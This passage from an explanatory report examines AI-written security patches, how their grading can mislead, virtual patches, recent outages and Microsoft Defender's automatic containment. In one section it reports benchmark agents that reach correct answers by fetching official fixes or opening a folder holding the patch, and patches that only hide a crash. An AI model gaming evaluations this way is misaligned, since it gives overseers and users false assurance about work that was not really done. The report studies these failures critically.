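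|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, six complex flaws | 86% (Naik's subset) | 26% (1Password) |
| Three best of 11 agents, 213 flaws (Shen and colleagues) | Over 97% | Roughly half |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 112 bugs (Le and colleagues) | 90.2% | 60.7% |

The models are improving. On the same 112 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.0's patches passed the developers' tests in 43.8% of cases and Sonnet 4.5's in 48.2%. Le and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound on quality, because a developer's test can be so narrow that it fails a good patch. But the rates could also overstate quality, because the bugs come from projects that are probably better maintained than most, and a patch can pass the test and still be wrong.

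If attackers are already using an exploit, a patch that blocks it gives defenders more time, even if the patch only hides the crash and breaks a feature, as long as nobody records the flaw as fixed. Le and colleagues call such a patch "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance, but that is too strong as a general rule.

### What else changes a score

Test results can depend as much on the test conditions as on the model. In one of Le and colleagues' experiments, telling the agent how to build and test C and C++ programs raised the share of crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%. The share of bugs whose patches passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, a difference of two bugs out of 25.

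Agents also found answers that the researchers had left accessible. One agent with web access fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history, as a human developer might, and copied an earlier fix almost line by line. In an early version of the setup, an agent could open the folder that contained the correct patch.

The grading software also failed some correct patches. One agent fixed a flaw correctly and updated a test to match. The official test changed the same lines, so the software couldn't install the official test and recorded a failure. Conflicts like this affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run before the researchers changed their procedure.

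Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets that other researchers use to measure AI patching. Three, including SEC-bench, which Shen and colleagues had examined, test only whether the supplied attack still works after the patch. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests that buyers ask vendors whether their scores include tests written by maintainers and whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history.

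### When checking is as hard as writing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, tells developers in Wheeler's guide not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. Wheeler considers AI especially good at fixes confined to one line or a few adjacent lines, once it knows what needs fixing, and weakest on complex flaws, where a fix depends on knowledge of the particular project. This assessment is for 2026, and Wheeler expects models to improve.

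It also quotes an argument from Mierczuk and colleagues that a reviewer often needs at least as much understanding to be confident that a patch for a complex flaw is correct as to write a good one. A reviewer of the mruby patch, for example, has to trace the crash from the virtual machine back to the compiler, and anyone who has done that can correct the number in the compiler without help.

At a success rate of 26%, a reviewer would read about four patches on average to find a good one. Later patches should take less time than the first because the reviewer already understands the flaw. But if understanding the flaw is most of the work, AI saves little of it. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that using AI to patch complex flaws may be a poor use of resources.

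The argument is weaker for maintainers who know their code well, since a patch that is nearly right can save them time. It is strongest for a company that installs an agent to fix software nobody on its staff knows well. A reviewer there may approve a patch because the crash has stopped, which the automatic checks had already shown.

### Tests and AI reviewers as substitutes

If human review is this expensive, better automatic checks would be valuable. When 1Password asked the AI companies for comment, Anthropic replied that automatic checks should run the patched program as well as inspect the code, and that experts should do the final review for now.

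A patching product can't directly use the strictest checks in the research, because they depend on a correct fix, which doesn't yet exist for a new flaw. Le and colleagues took their tests from the developers' finished fixes, and Shen and colleagues compared each patched program with one that already had a correct patch. A maintainer could instead write a test before the agent writes the patch, then use it to decide whether to accept the patch. This could take less time than reviewing several patches, but the maintainer would have to work out what the program should do.

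Trying many variants of an attack is easier to automate, because a fuzzer can generate them from the original. In Shen and colleagues' tests, this showed that about a fifth of the best agents' apparent successes were failures. Most of the patches that failed only the later check had stopped every attack tried but broken something else.

An AI reviewer could in principle notice that kind of damage, but 1Password's results with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are discouraging. As graders, the two models missed nine in ten of the patches that repeated the Copy Fail error, even though one of them always came from a different company than the model that wrote the patch. Newer models may do better, but they would also need a more reliable reference answer than these graders had, or the ability to work without one.

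### What a proof covers

A formal proof can cover all of a program's inputs, while tests try only some. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do, and the proof then shows that the code meets it. A small program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, whether a person or a language model.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found.

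One of the results is a proof about a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, it is a far stronger guarantee than any amount of fuzzing. But it doesn't cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, or programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't. It also doesn't show that the library gives the right answers.

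Trying to prove that all of mruby was memory-safe would have exposed the flaw in the agent's patch, because other functions could still read the wrong memory. If the agent had added its check to all of those functions, the proof might have succeeded even though the program would still sometimes use the wrong arguments. The defensive PHP patch could also pass such a proof, since refusing valid input isn't a memory error. The proof wouldn't cover the Spring AI flaw, which wasn't a memory error either.

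A broader specification could require a patch to preserve the program's behavior on every input that didn't previously cause a crash. That would catch the PHP patch, which rejects input that used to work. But it would also reject the mruby developers' correct fix, because the original flaw sometimes made the program use the wrong arguments without crashing, and the fix changes that behavior. Someone therefore has to decide which existing behaviors are intended.

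*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal-methods company Galois, argues that AI can now automate proof construction, the hardest part of verification. The 123 libraries are good evidence for this. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) replies in effect that the difficulty then moves to the specification, which never states perfectly what people want. Saxe adds that modern programs are usually parts of larger systems spread across organizations that don't share their code, so nobody can verify the whole system without risky simplifications.

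Proofs could still reduce the number of patches people have to read. A maintainer could approve a specification once and let an agent merge any patch for which the proof still holds, which would put merging at L3. This would suit a library that decodes images or compresses files, because its required behavior is fairly easy to state and rarely changes. It would suit the document search much less well, because the company would have to specify who may see which documents and update the specification whenever somebody changed jobs.

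## From accepted fix to running system: deployment, virtual patches and outages

Organizations that use a program decide for themselves when to deploy a merged fix, because installing even a correct patch can go wrong. The maintainer tested it on a few machines, but a bank or an airline will run it on its own hardware, alongside other programs and under heavy traffic.

### How operators limit the damage from a bad update

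Many organizations require approval for changes to important systems. An engineer describes the change, the tests it has passed, when it will happen and how to undo it, and a manager or committee then approves or rejects it. Routine updates, such as the monthly ones for laptops, often have standing approval instead, which puts them at L3.

Operators also release updates in stages. They install the new version on a small share of machines, watch for crashes and errors, and continue only if it runs normally. Suppose a company with 10,000 servers starts with 100. If the update crashes every machine, the company loses only those 100. But if it crashes one machine in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that all 100 keep running and the update goes on to the rest.

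A program can manage these stages by itself, comparing error rates with limits the operator set in advance. Microsoft normally sends a change first to a test group with no customer data, then to its own staff, and then to customers, in five groups over several days. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* covered an incident in which a hidden defect made the release system misread its instructions and send a change to all the groups at once.

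If an update causes trouble, the operator can roll back to the previous version, but this can take hours. During the outage covered in CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, Microsoft began restoring the "last known good" configuration of its cloud network at 17:40 UTC. The outage lasted more than six hours after that, partly because Microsoft restored service in phases to avoid a second collapse. Rolling back is harder if the new version has already changed stored data into a format that the old version can't read.

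### Cloudflare's service

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, so it can see which parts of a site receive traffic and block suspicious requests. On September 3, 2026, it opened early access to a service that combines these abilities with GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model trained for security work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare taps OpenAI’s cyber models to find and block code flaws* (2026). The service is invitation-only and starts with one application, whose code the customer authorizes Cloudflare to inspect.

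*Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* (Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues) describes how Cloudflare collects data on which web addresses are in use, how much traffic they get and whether anyone has been probing them. An agent then works out which part of the code handles each address, and other agents search those parts for flaws. Heavy traffic can lead an agent to examine some code more closely or raise a flaw's risk rating, but only evidence in the code counts as proof of a flaw.

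For each finding, the service proposes a code patch and sometimes a rule for Cloudflare's web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the site. The model can't apply anything it proposes. Programs outside the model check each proposal, and the workflow stops if a check fails. Cloudflare's staff then validate the results before the customer sees them. They test firewall rules on made-up requests, not the customer's real traffic.

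| Step | Who carries it out | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the code to inspect | The customer | The customer |
| Searching for flaws and drafting fixes | AI agents and automatic checks | Nobody, within the customer's access limits |
| Sending results to the customer | Cloudflare | Cloudflare's staff |
| Merging and deploying a code patch | The customer | The customer |
| Deploying a firewall rule | Cloudflare, if authorized | The customer, each time or in advance |

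The last row involves some interpretation. Sanderson and colleagues write that customers review every result before deciding whether to deploy a change, but they also write that Cloudflare will deploy firewall rules itself if a customer has authorized it to defend the site. These statements are consistent if customers can give standing permission for firewall rules but must still decide on every code patch. A customer who gives that permission no longer approves individual rules, although someone at Cloudflare has apparently checked each one.

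Cloudflare calls the investigation "semi-automated", which is fair. The agents do most of the searching and drafting unattended, while people control what leaves Cloudflare and any changes to the customer's code.

### Virtual patches

A firewall rule of this kind is a virtual patch, which temporarily blocks attacks on a flaw without changing the flawed code. One of Cloudflare's examples involves HTTP method overrides. A web request has a method, such as GET to read a page or DELETE to remove something, and some applications accept an extra instruction to treat one method as another.

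Suppose a shop's website checks that a user is an administrator whenever a DELETE request arrives. An attacker sends a POST request, which doesn't trigger the check, with an instruction to treat it as DELETE, and the application removes a product. The proper fix is to check the user's permission after the application works out the real method. Until developers have written and tested that fix, a firewall rule can block any request to the product pages that contains this instruction.

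Vendors have good reasons to automate this step before they automate code deployment. Adding the rule doesn't require rebuilding or restarting the application, and deleting it restores the earlier behavior within minutes. The rule can also cover a single address, so a mistake affects only part of the site. Cloudflare limits its rules to the methods, addresses and other details that an attack needs, and proposes no rule when it can't match a flaw to a specific address.

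A virtual patch has some of the same weaknesses as the AI-written patches that stopped a known attack but left the flaw in place. An attacker may find a version of the request that the firewall rule doesn't match, or bypass the firewall through an internal network. A rule that is too broad also blocks customers. Techzine's *Cloudflare addresses vulnerabilities with AI service* explains that the rule is only meant to give the team time to fix the flaw, but a team that sees the attacks stop may put off that fix.

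Microsoft announced a similar idea, called vulnerability shielding, at its Ignite 2026 conference. The Microsoft Defender feature "autonomously protects exposed systems before and during active attacks" to give security teams more time to install permanent patches. The word "autonomously" suggests that nobody approves each protective action, which would put shielding at L3 or above.

It is unclear whether administrators have to turn shielding on or whether it is on by default, as automatic malware removal became for many customers in 2021.

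### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Even small, quick updates can do serious damage if they go everywhere at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its Falcon software on Windows computers. The rules required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected about 8.5 million computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

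CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. But many computers crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the Falcon program to avoid bad updates. That setting didn't apply to detection rules, so those customers lacked an approval gate they thought they had.

Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released detection rules in stages and let customers choose when to receive them. It also added tests and made the program check how many inputs it has before reading them. No language model was involved in the outage, but Microsoft and Cloudflare could have the same problem if they sent a faulty virtual patch to many customers at once.

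### The outages of November 2026

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple all had serious outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws were to blame. That account comes from three anonymous sources who spoke to The Washington Sun.

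Organizations do face pressure to patch. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos had found. But officials have publicly tied only one of the five outages, the NSA's, to a security patch.

Email and other Microsoft 365 services failed for almost 24 hours from November 12, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. A defect in a July update to the servers that direct network traffic caused the outage. The update had passed load tests and run worldwide without trouble, but Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the tests had focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect does less harm.

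In its final report, Microsoft (2026) says the defect emerged when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then also failed. At the worst point, reached within two hours, over 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft couldn't quickly roll back a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write an update to undo it.

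Microsoft said the outage did not come from "AI / agents" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The company didn't immediately explain what the July update was for, so the update may or may not have been a security fix. It was hardly rushed, given how long it had been running.

On November 13 a network failure stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reported that a contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing old equipment at a remote site. The head of the FAA later told Congress that the failure began with a faulty fiber-optic line and the installation of a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas (*FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop*,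 Aero Crew News, 2026). The work flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system.

Technicians carried out this hardware upgrade, with no reported role for AI. Richardson (2026) reported in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* that the FAA responded by halting all further installations of the new routers.

JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with online banking on November 16, and the problem spread to Zelle payments at other banks. The company blamed a software bug (Dina 2026, *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages*). It is not publicly known whether the bug came from a security patch, or whether an AI wrote or deployed the faulty code.

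The NSA's internal classified network failed on November 17 during what the agency called "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that systems had not come back up after the agency patched flaws in PHP. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who confirmed this. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be working again by November 20.

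AI had helped find the PHP flaws that prompted an urgent alert in October, and Clayton linked the outage to that alert. But Matishak wrote that it was unknown whether AI had found the particular flaw involved. It is also unknown whether an AI wrote or installed the patch.

Also on November 17, an internal Apple update took down Apple Music, the App Store and other services. Apple hasn't said what the update was meant to do, and it is unknown whether AI wrote or deployed it.

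Some of the outages may have coincided by chance. The research chief of Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, called the cluster "a bit of a coincidence" and said outages were trending downward (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the causes differed (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Vasant Dhar of New York University complained that nobody had given a full explanation (ABC News, 2026, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*).

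The outages are therefore poor evidence about AI systems that deploy fixes by themselves. At most, they suggest that AI finds flaws faster than organizations can safely install patches. An organization that cut short its testing to keep up would have the same trouble whether a person or an agent deployed the patch.

### Speed against the risk of a bad fix

The argument for deploying fixes without human approval is that attackers may exploit a flaw during the wait. Deployment becomes more urgent once a fix is published, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers already use language models to do this.

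A bad fix can do more harm than the flaw would have. Most flaws are never exploited at a given company, but a fix that crashes the payment system does damage immediately. Automation can also spread a mistake before anyone notices it. In July 2026 an automated maintenance process removed network routes in one of Microsoft's cloud regions and disrupted its services for several hours, according to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026).

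A small calculation with invented figures shows how the balance shifts. Let $h$ be the chance of a break-in while a fix waits for approval, and $B$ the cost of a break-in. Let $r$ be the chance that the fix is harmful and the approver would have stopped it, and $C$ the cost of deploying a harmful fix. Waiting is cheaper than deploying everywhere at once if

$$rC > hB$$

Suppose approval takes a day, a break-in costs $2 million, and the approver would stop a harmful fix 8% of the time. A harmful code patch costs $300,000, while a harmful virtual patch costs $10,000 because staff can withdraw it within minutes. The chance of a break-in is 0.5% on an ordinary day and 5% when attackers are exploiting the flaw.

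The company could also deploy in stages without approval, starting with 5% of its machines for an hour. Assume that any harm shows up in that hour and costs 5% of the full amount, and that the chance of a break-in is proportional to the time and the share of machines left unprotected. The expected costs are then roughly:

| Fix and situation | Wait a day for approval | Deploy everywhere at once | Deploy in stages |
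|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch, ordinary day | $10,000 | $24,000 | $1,600 |
| Code patch, active attacks | $100,000 | $24,000 | $5,200 |
| Virtual patch, ordinary day | $10,000 | $800 | $400 |
| Virtual patch, active attacks | $100,000 | $800 | $4,000 |

With these figures, on an ordinary day it is better to wait for approval than to deploy a code patch everywhere at once. Immediate deployment becomes better when the daily chance of a break-in exceeds 1.2%. A virtual patch is worth deploying without approval in both situations. During active attacks, it is worth deploying everywhere at once instead of in stages, because an hour of exposure does more harm than the occasional bad rule.

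The results depend heavily on the cost of an outage. If an outage from a harmful code patch cost $3 million, as it easily could at a large bank, deploying a patch everywhere at once would have an expected cost of $240,000, and waiting would be cheaper even during active attacks. The 8% is also a guess. Experts rejected far more than 8% of AI-written patches in the studies, but many of the rejected patches left a flaw open without causing an outage, and a busy approver may miss problems that a careful expert would find.

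Staged deployment looks best for code patches only because of the assumption that harm appears within an hour. CrowdStrike's faulty rules fit that assumption because they crashed computers almost immediately, but Microsoft's July update ran for more than three months before it failed. A human reviewer would probably have approved that update too, since it had passed its load tests.

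## Microsoft Defender's attack disruption: containment that acts by default

Containment is usually more urgent than patching because the intruder is already inside. Since 2023, Microsoft's Defender security suite has included automatic attack disruption, which cuts off computers and accounts during an attack without human approval. The feature is on by default. Microsoft has steadily expanded what it may do, and since late 2025 it can also restrict accounts and computers the attacker hasn't reached yet.

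### From scattered signals to one incident

According to Microsoft, Defender's attack disruption combines signals from computers, login services, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies which computers and accounts the attacker is using and contains them.

Suppose an accountant opens an attachment from an unknown sender. A script starts on the accountant's laptop, and ten minutes later their account tries to log in to 40 other machines. Each event could be innocent, since the sender may be a new supplier, IT staff also run scripts, and backup tools log in to many machines. An innocent explanation for all three together is much harder to find. Defender could then contain the laptop and the account but not the 40 machines, which are only targets.

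Attack disruption uses machine learning to make these decisions, but it is not mainly a language-model agent. Microsoft says it uses graph models (which represent connections between accounts and machines), boosted decision trees (which add up the results of many small decision trees), neural networks and small language models built for this purpose. In an independent analysis, *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), trackr.live considers the graph models the most important part for defenders. Links between computers, accounts and email can help distinguish an intruder moving through a network from a developer with several remote sessions open.

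Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* calls this layer "deterministic, policy-bound" and distinguishes it from the AI agents that investigate incidents. The description fits the actions better than the decision to take them, because Defender chooses from a short list of actions that Microsoft has defined but uses statistical models to help determine whether the evidence is strong enough to act.

Customers can't check these models in advance the way they could check a SOAR playbook. They rely on Microsoft's judgment of when to act, and Microsoft keeps adjusting the detectors.

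### How its powers have grown

| Introduced | What Defender may do without approval | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Contain a device | Its connections to machines that Defender doesn't protect |
| 2023 | Disable an account | Nothing that requires that account |
| 2023 | Contain a user | The account itself, and normal communication where possible |
| April 2025 | Restrict a critical server | The server's essential functions |
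| November 2025 | Pause new Windows policies, or block restarts in Safe Mode | Policies already in force, and normal restarts |
| May 2026 | Isolate a workstation | Its connection to Defender, and any exceptions the customer has set |

Containing a device is different from isolating it. When Defender contains a device, other computers running Defender block communication with it. This works even if the suspect device doesn't run Defender, but it does little about a compromised laptop in a café with no colleagues' computers nearby. When Defender isolates a device, the software on that device cuts its own network connection, so its location doesn't matter. If the laptop is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days, according to trackr.live.

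Disabling an account locks it at the login service, while containing a user leaves the account active but has protected computers refuse its connections. When Microsoft announced user containment in October 2023, it said this would work even on users with the highest permission level.

Critical servers were harder to contain safely. A domain controller checks logins for a whole Windows network, so isolating one could stop everybody from working. In April 2025, a Microsoft employee posting as AvivSharon (2025) announced in *Automatic attack disruption* that Defender would block only the network functions an attacker was using on such servers and keep the essential ones running. The same update let Defender block the network addresses of devices that an organization doesn't manage or know about.

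Mohsin and colleagues' example platform leaves decisions about critical servers to an analyst, whereas Microsoft keeps the action automatic but limits its scope. This reduces the damage from a mistake if Defender has correctly identified the server as critical. trackr.live advises customers to check that identification before relying on it.

Attack disruption has also spread beyond Microsoft's own products. Microsoft (2025) announced that the feature would work with data from Amazon's cloud service AWS, the login provider Okta and the email security company Proofpoint. In *Ignite 2026* (2026), Microsoft added automatic disabling of compromised accounts on GitHub, where developers store code, and confirmed that vulnerability shielding is also on by default.

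### Acting before the attacker arrives

Predictive shielding, introduced in November 2025, starts once Defender detects an attack in progress. Defender places the attacker's activity on a map of the organization's accounts, machines, permissions and known weaknesses. It then predicts where the attacker will go next, often narrowing tens of thousands of possible paths to a few, according to Microsoft.

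Defender can restrict users whose passwords the attacker may be able to steal. The restriction is milder than usual because these users may have done nothing wrong. Microsoft says it blocks new sessions but doesn't end existing ones. Defender can also stop devices from restarting in Safe Mode, a stripped-down version of Windows that attackers use to get around security software.

The third option is to pause changes to Group Policy, the Windows system that administrators use to send settings to many computers at once. Microsoft (2026) says this helped during an attack on a large educational institution. The attacker already had one domain administrator account, which gave control over the whole Windows network, and obtained more on the second day. Defender then disrupted five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to log in or reach other machines.

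But the attacker still had other privileged accounts. On the fifth day, the attacker used Group Policy to distribute settings that switched off some of Defender's protections. Defender detected this and paused new policies on the devices within the attacker's reach, which protected about 85% of them from the harmful settings. About ten minutes later, the attacker tried to use Group Policy to distribute ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. That attempt encrypted no machines.

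The attacker also sent ransomware directly to machines and encrypted a few that way. Microsoft says that, overall, Defender fully protected about 97% of the devices the attacker tried to encrypt.

This is good evidence for acting without approval, because an analyst who took more than ten minutes to approve the pause would have been too late. Microsoft's claim that it saved 700 devices from encryption is less certain, because 700 is the number of devices that applied the pause, and the ransomware might not have run successfully on all of them.

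Microsoft also doesn't say what the institution's staff did in the three days between the two rounds of containment. Defender slowed the attacker, but someone still had to find the remaining compromised accounts.

Pausing Group Policy can also delay legitimate changes, including ones administrators make in response to the attack. Microsoft acknowledges that leaving such restrictions on permanently "breaks operations", so Defender applies them only during an attack.

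### What customers can limit or switch off

Full automatic isolation was still in preview in mid-2026. It works only on employees' workstations that run Defender, not on servers. Isolation ends automatically after a set period, and security staff can end it sooner, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

Automatic release prevents a mistaken containment from keeping someone offline indefinitely. But it also lets a device reconnect without human approval, so if nobody investigates in time, the attacker's software could still be on it.

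Microsoft says security teams can undo every automatic action. According to trackr.live, however, a remote worker's device that sends all its traffic through a VPN can't reach Defender's cloud service once it is isolated, so staff may have trouble releasing it remotely. Mac users also get no message explaining why their connection has stopped working, and may assume that the network is down.

Customers can exclude accounts, network addresses and groups of devices from automatic containment, though Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. They can also let chosen programs keep communicating while a device is isolated, for example to finish a backup. These exceptions also apply when isolation is automatic, and a long list of them could let the attacker keep communicating from the device.

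The automation levels, whose default Microsoft changed in 2021, are easier to misunderstand. At the strictest "semi" level, a person must approve every remediation action, such as the removal of a malicious file. But Microsoft says that attack disruption can still act without manual approval under "semi". A company that chose "semi" to keep people in charge of responses may therefore require approval to delete a file but not to cut off the whole computer.

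To prevent automatic containment for a group of devices, customers must select "no automated response", which also turns off automatic investigation for that group. None of the automation levels makes Defender prepare a containment action and wait for approval, so customers in effect choose between L3 and no automatic containment.

Ghanem accepts the same choice for fast attacks, but some attacks are slower. A company might reasonably want to approve any containment of its executives' laptops during working hours but leave it automatic at night.

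To turn off attack disruption altogether, a customer has to open a support case and briefly explain why. The customer still gets the alerts after that, but Defender takes no automatic action. Attack disruption fits the definition of bounded autonomy only loosely, because Microsoft sets most of the limits and customers can narrow them.

### Where QNET's 128 seconds went

Microsoft has published a timeline of one automatic isolation at QNET, an international direct-selling company with a small security team. Between 08:30 and 09:22, an employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to download more code. That code ran at 09:23:20, and two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts within the same second.

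| Time | Event | Seconds since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | The malicious code runs and Defender raises two alerts | |
| 09:25:02 | Defender selects isolation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | Defender starts the isolation procedure | 14 |
| 09:25:28 | The device is isolated | 12 |

Defender used 80% of the 128 seconds to choose a response. It combined the alerts, found no sign that the attacker had moved to other machines, and chose to isolate the device because the malicious code was already running on it. Disabling the employee's account would not have stopped that code. Isolating the device took the remaining 26 seconds.

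At L2, Defender would have stopped at 09:25:02 and waited for approval. If an analyst had approved the request ten minutes later, the attacker would have had about 12 minutes after the first alert instead of two. Microsoft says the delay could have allowed the attacker to steal passwords and establish a lasting foothold. That is plausible, but nobody knows what this attacker would have done. Microsoft saw no attempt to reach other machines before or after the isolation.

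The 128 seconds also exclude the time before the first alert. The employee may have opened the file as much as 53 minutes earlier. By the time Defender isolated the device, the downloaded code had already run and begun preparing to stay on the machine. Defender prevented further downloads, but somebody still had to clean the device.

In Microsoft's account, Ben Bredenkamp, group chief information officer at QI Group, says the team at QNET can now start investigating an attack without also racing to contain it. This is probably the main benefit for a small team, especially outside working hours. But this is one successful case that Microsoft chose to publish, and it can't show how often Defender isolates the wrong device.

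### 99% or 99.99%

Microsoft gives several figures for how reliable attack disruption is. The natural way to compare them is to read each as precision, the share of actions that were correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct actions}}{\text{correct actions} + \text{mistaken actions}}$$

| Where Microsoft gives the figure | Its wording | Mistakes per 10,000 actions, if it means precision |
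|---|---|---|
| QNET case | 99% precision | 100 |
| Product documentation | 99% or higher confidence | At most 100 |
| Predictive shielding announcement | Over 99% confidence | Fewer than 100 |
| *The agentic SOC* | 99.99% confidence | 1 |

At 99% precision, attack disruption would make 100 times as many mistakes as at 99.99%. In November 2025 Microsoft said that it had disabled nearly half a million compromised accounts in recent months. If that total includes accounts disabled by mistake, they would number about 5,000 at 99% precision and about 50 at 99.99%.

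Both figures could be true if 99% is the minimum for each detector and 99.99% is the average across all actions. But then nearly all the detectors would have to perform far above the minimum. If 1% of actions came from detectors with 99% precision, those detectors alone would produce one mistake per 10,000 actions, and every other action would have to be correct to keep the average at 99.99%.

*The agentic SOC* doesn't define "confidence" in the 99.99% figure. It could also mean the model's estimate of the probability that a particular device is compromised. Such an estimate is useful only if somebody has checked it against the results, because a model can be 99.99% confident and wrong much more often than once in 10,000 cases. Or the figure could mean that customers never reversed 99.99% of actions, which would miss mistakes that nobody noticed or reported.

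In its documentation, Microsoft defines confidence more clearly, as the precision of its detectors measured on production data. Before releasing a detector widely, Microsoft runs it in an audit mode to check its quality. To judge whether a detector was right, Microsoft combines the outputs of machine-learning models, correlation between products and classification by experts. The first two resemble the evidence Defender uses when it acts, so they may repeat its mistakes. The experts are a more independent check, but Microsoft doesn't say what share of cases they review.

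It is also unclear what counts as one mistake. If Defender misreads one incident and disables 20 accounts, that could be one mistake or 20. Microsoft says the same principles of confidence apply to predictive shielding, but precision there can't mean that the restricted accounts were compromised, since Defender restricts them before the attacker reaches them. It might mean only that the attack was real.

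A precision of 99% means that 1% of Defender's actions are mistakes, not that it wrongly cuts off 1% of a company's computers. A company where Defender acts 20 times a year would expect one mistake every five years at 99%, and one every 500 years at 99.99%. Many companies would accept either rate in return for faster containment, but a hospital might find both too high for a computer in an operating room and could exclude that computer from automatic containment.

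Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses. trackr.live noted in May 2026 that Microsoft had not published overall false-positive rates or figures for how much attack disruption shortens attacks. Microsoft gives no separate error rates for isolating devices and disabling accounts, and doesn't say how many actions customers have reversed or how long affected users were locked out. It could probably count the reversals, because Defender records its actions in a central log where security staff can undo them.

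### When attackers trigger the containment

Even a very precise system can do harm if an attacker deliberately provokes it. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker could make an automated defense lock an organization out of its own systems. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, published the student paper in May 2026. In a laboratory test, misleading signals led Defender to disable all 18 accounts in a Windows domain, including the administrator's, so nobody could use the domain.

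CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) links this result to the new isolation feature, but Defender had been able to disable accounts since 2023. The test shows that such a lockout is possible, but not how likely one is in a company with thousands of accounts, several administrators and its own exclusions.

Microsoft's 99% figure is little reassurance here, because it comes from ordinary use, in which few attackers are likely to have tried to cause a lockout. Microsoft might not even count such a lockout as a mistake, because a real attacker would be on the network and the decision to respond would be correct, even though the response did what the attacker wanted.

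Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025, in which nobody was trying to misuse Defender. An employee entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts didn't realize Defender was doing this, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in senior security staff.

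Containment was probably right in that case, but the confusion wasted some of the time that containment had saved. Defender labels incidents in which it has acted automatically. In April 2026, according to its list of new features, Microsoft began previewing a view that lists active restrictions. This view might have prevented the false alarm if the analysts had known to look there.

Enriquez calls for governance controls, safeguards that depend on an account's privileges, and limits on what automated containment can do to a whole system. One such limit might require a person's approval once Defender has disabled a certain number of accounts. This would make a complete lockout harder to cause, but would also help an attacker who had really taken over many accounts. At the educational institution, Defender acted against more than a dozen compromised accounts and devices in the second round.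 With a limit of ten, it would have had to wait for approval while the attacker was distributing ransomware.

Excluding all administrator accounts from automatic containment involves a similar tradeoff. It would keep administrators from being locked out, but attackers want these accounts most, and the attacker at the institution used several. A narrower exception seems better, such as a single emergency administrator account that nobody uses for daily work and that triggers an alarm whenever someone signs in.

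Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, told CSO Online that automatic containment is most valuable to organizations with too few security staff, but needs careful tuning. If customers leave it unconfigured, attackers can use it against administrators' accounts to delay the response. Understaffed organizations may therefore be the least able to set it up safely.

A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment on the paper but said that customers should keep attack disruption on, since even a few more minutes can help an attacker. The company recommends adjusting automation levels and excluding specific users, devices or addresses instead of opting out, and said customers can reverse automatic actions at any time. Being able to reverse them is less helpful in a lockout like the one in the test, because someone with the necessary permissions must still be able to sign in.

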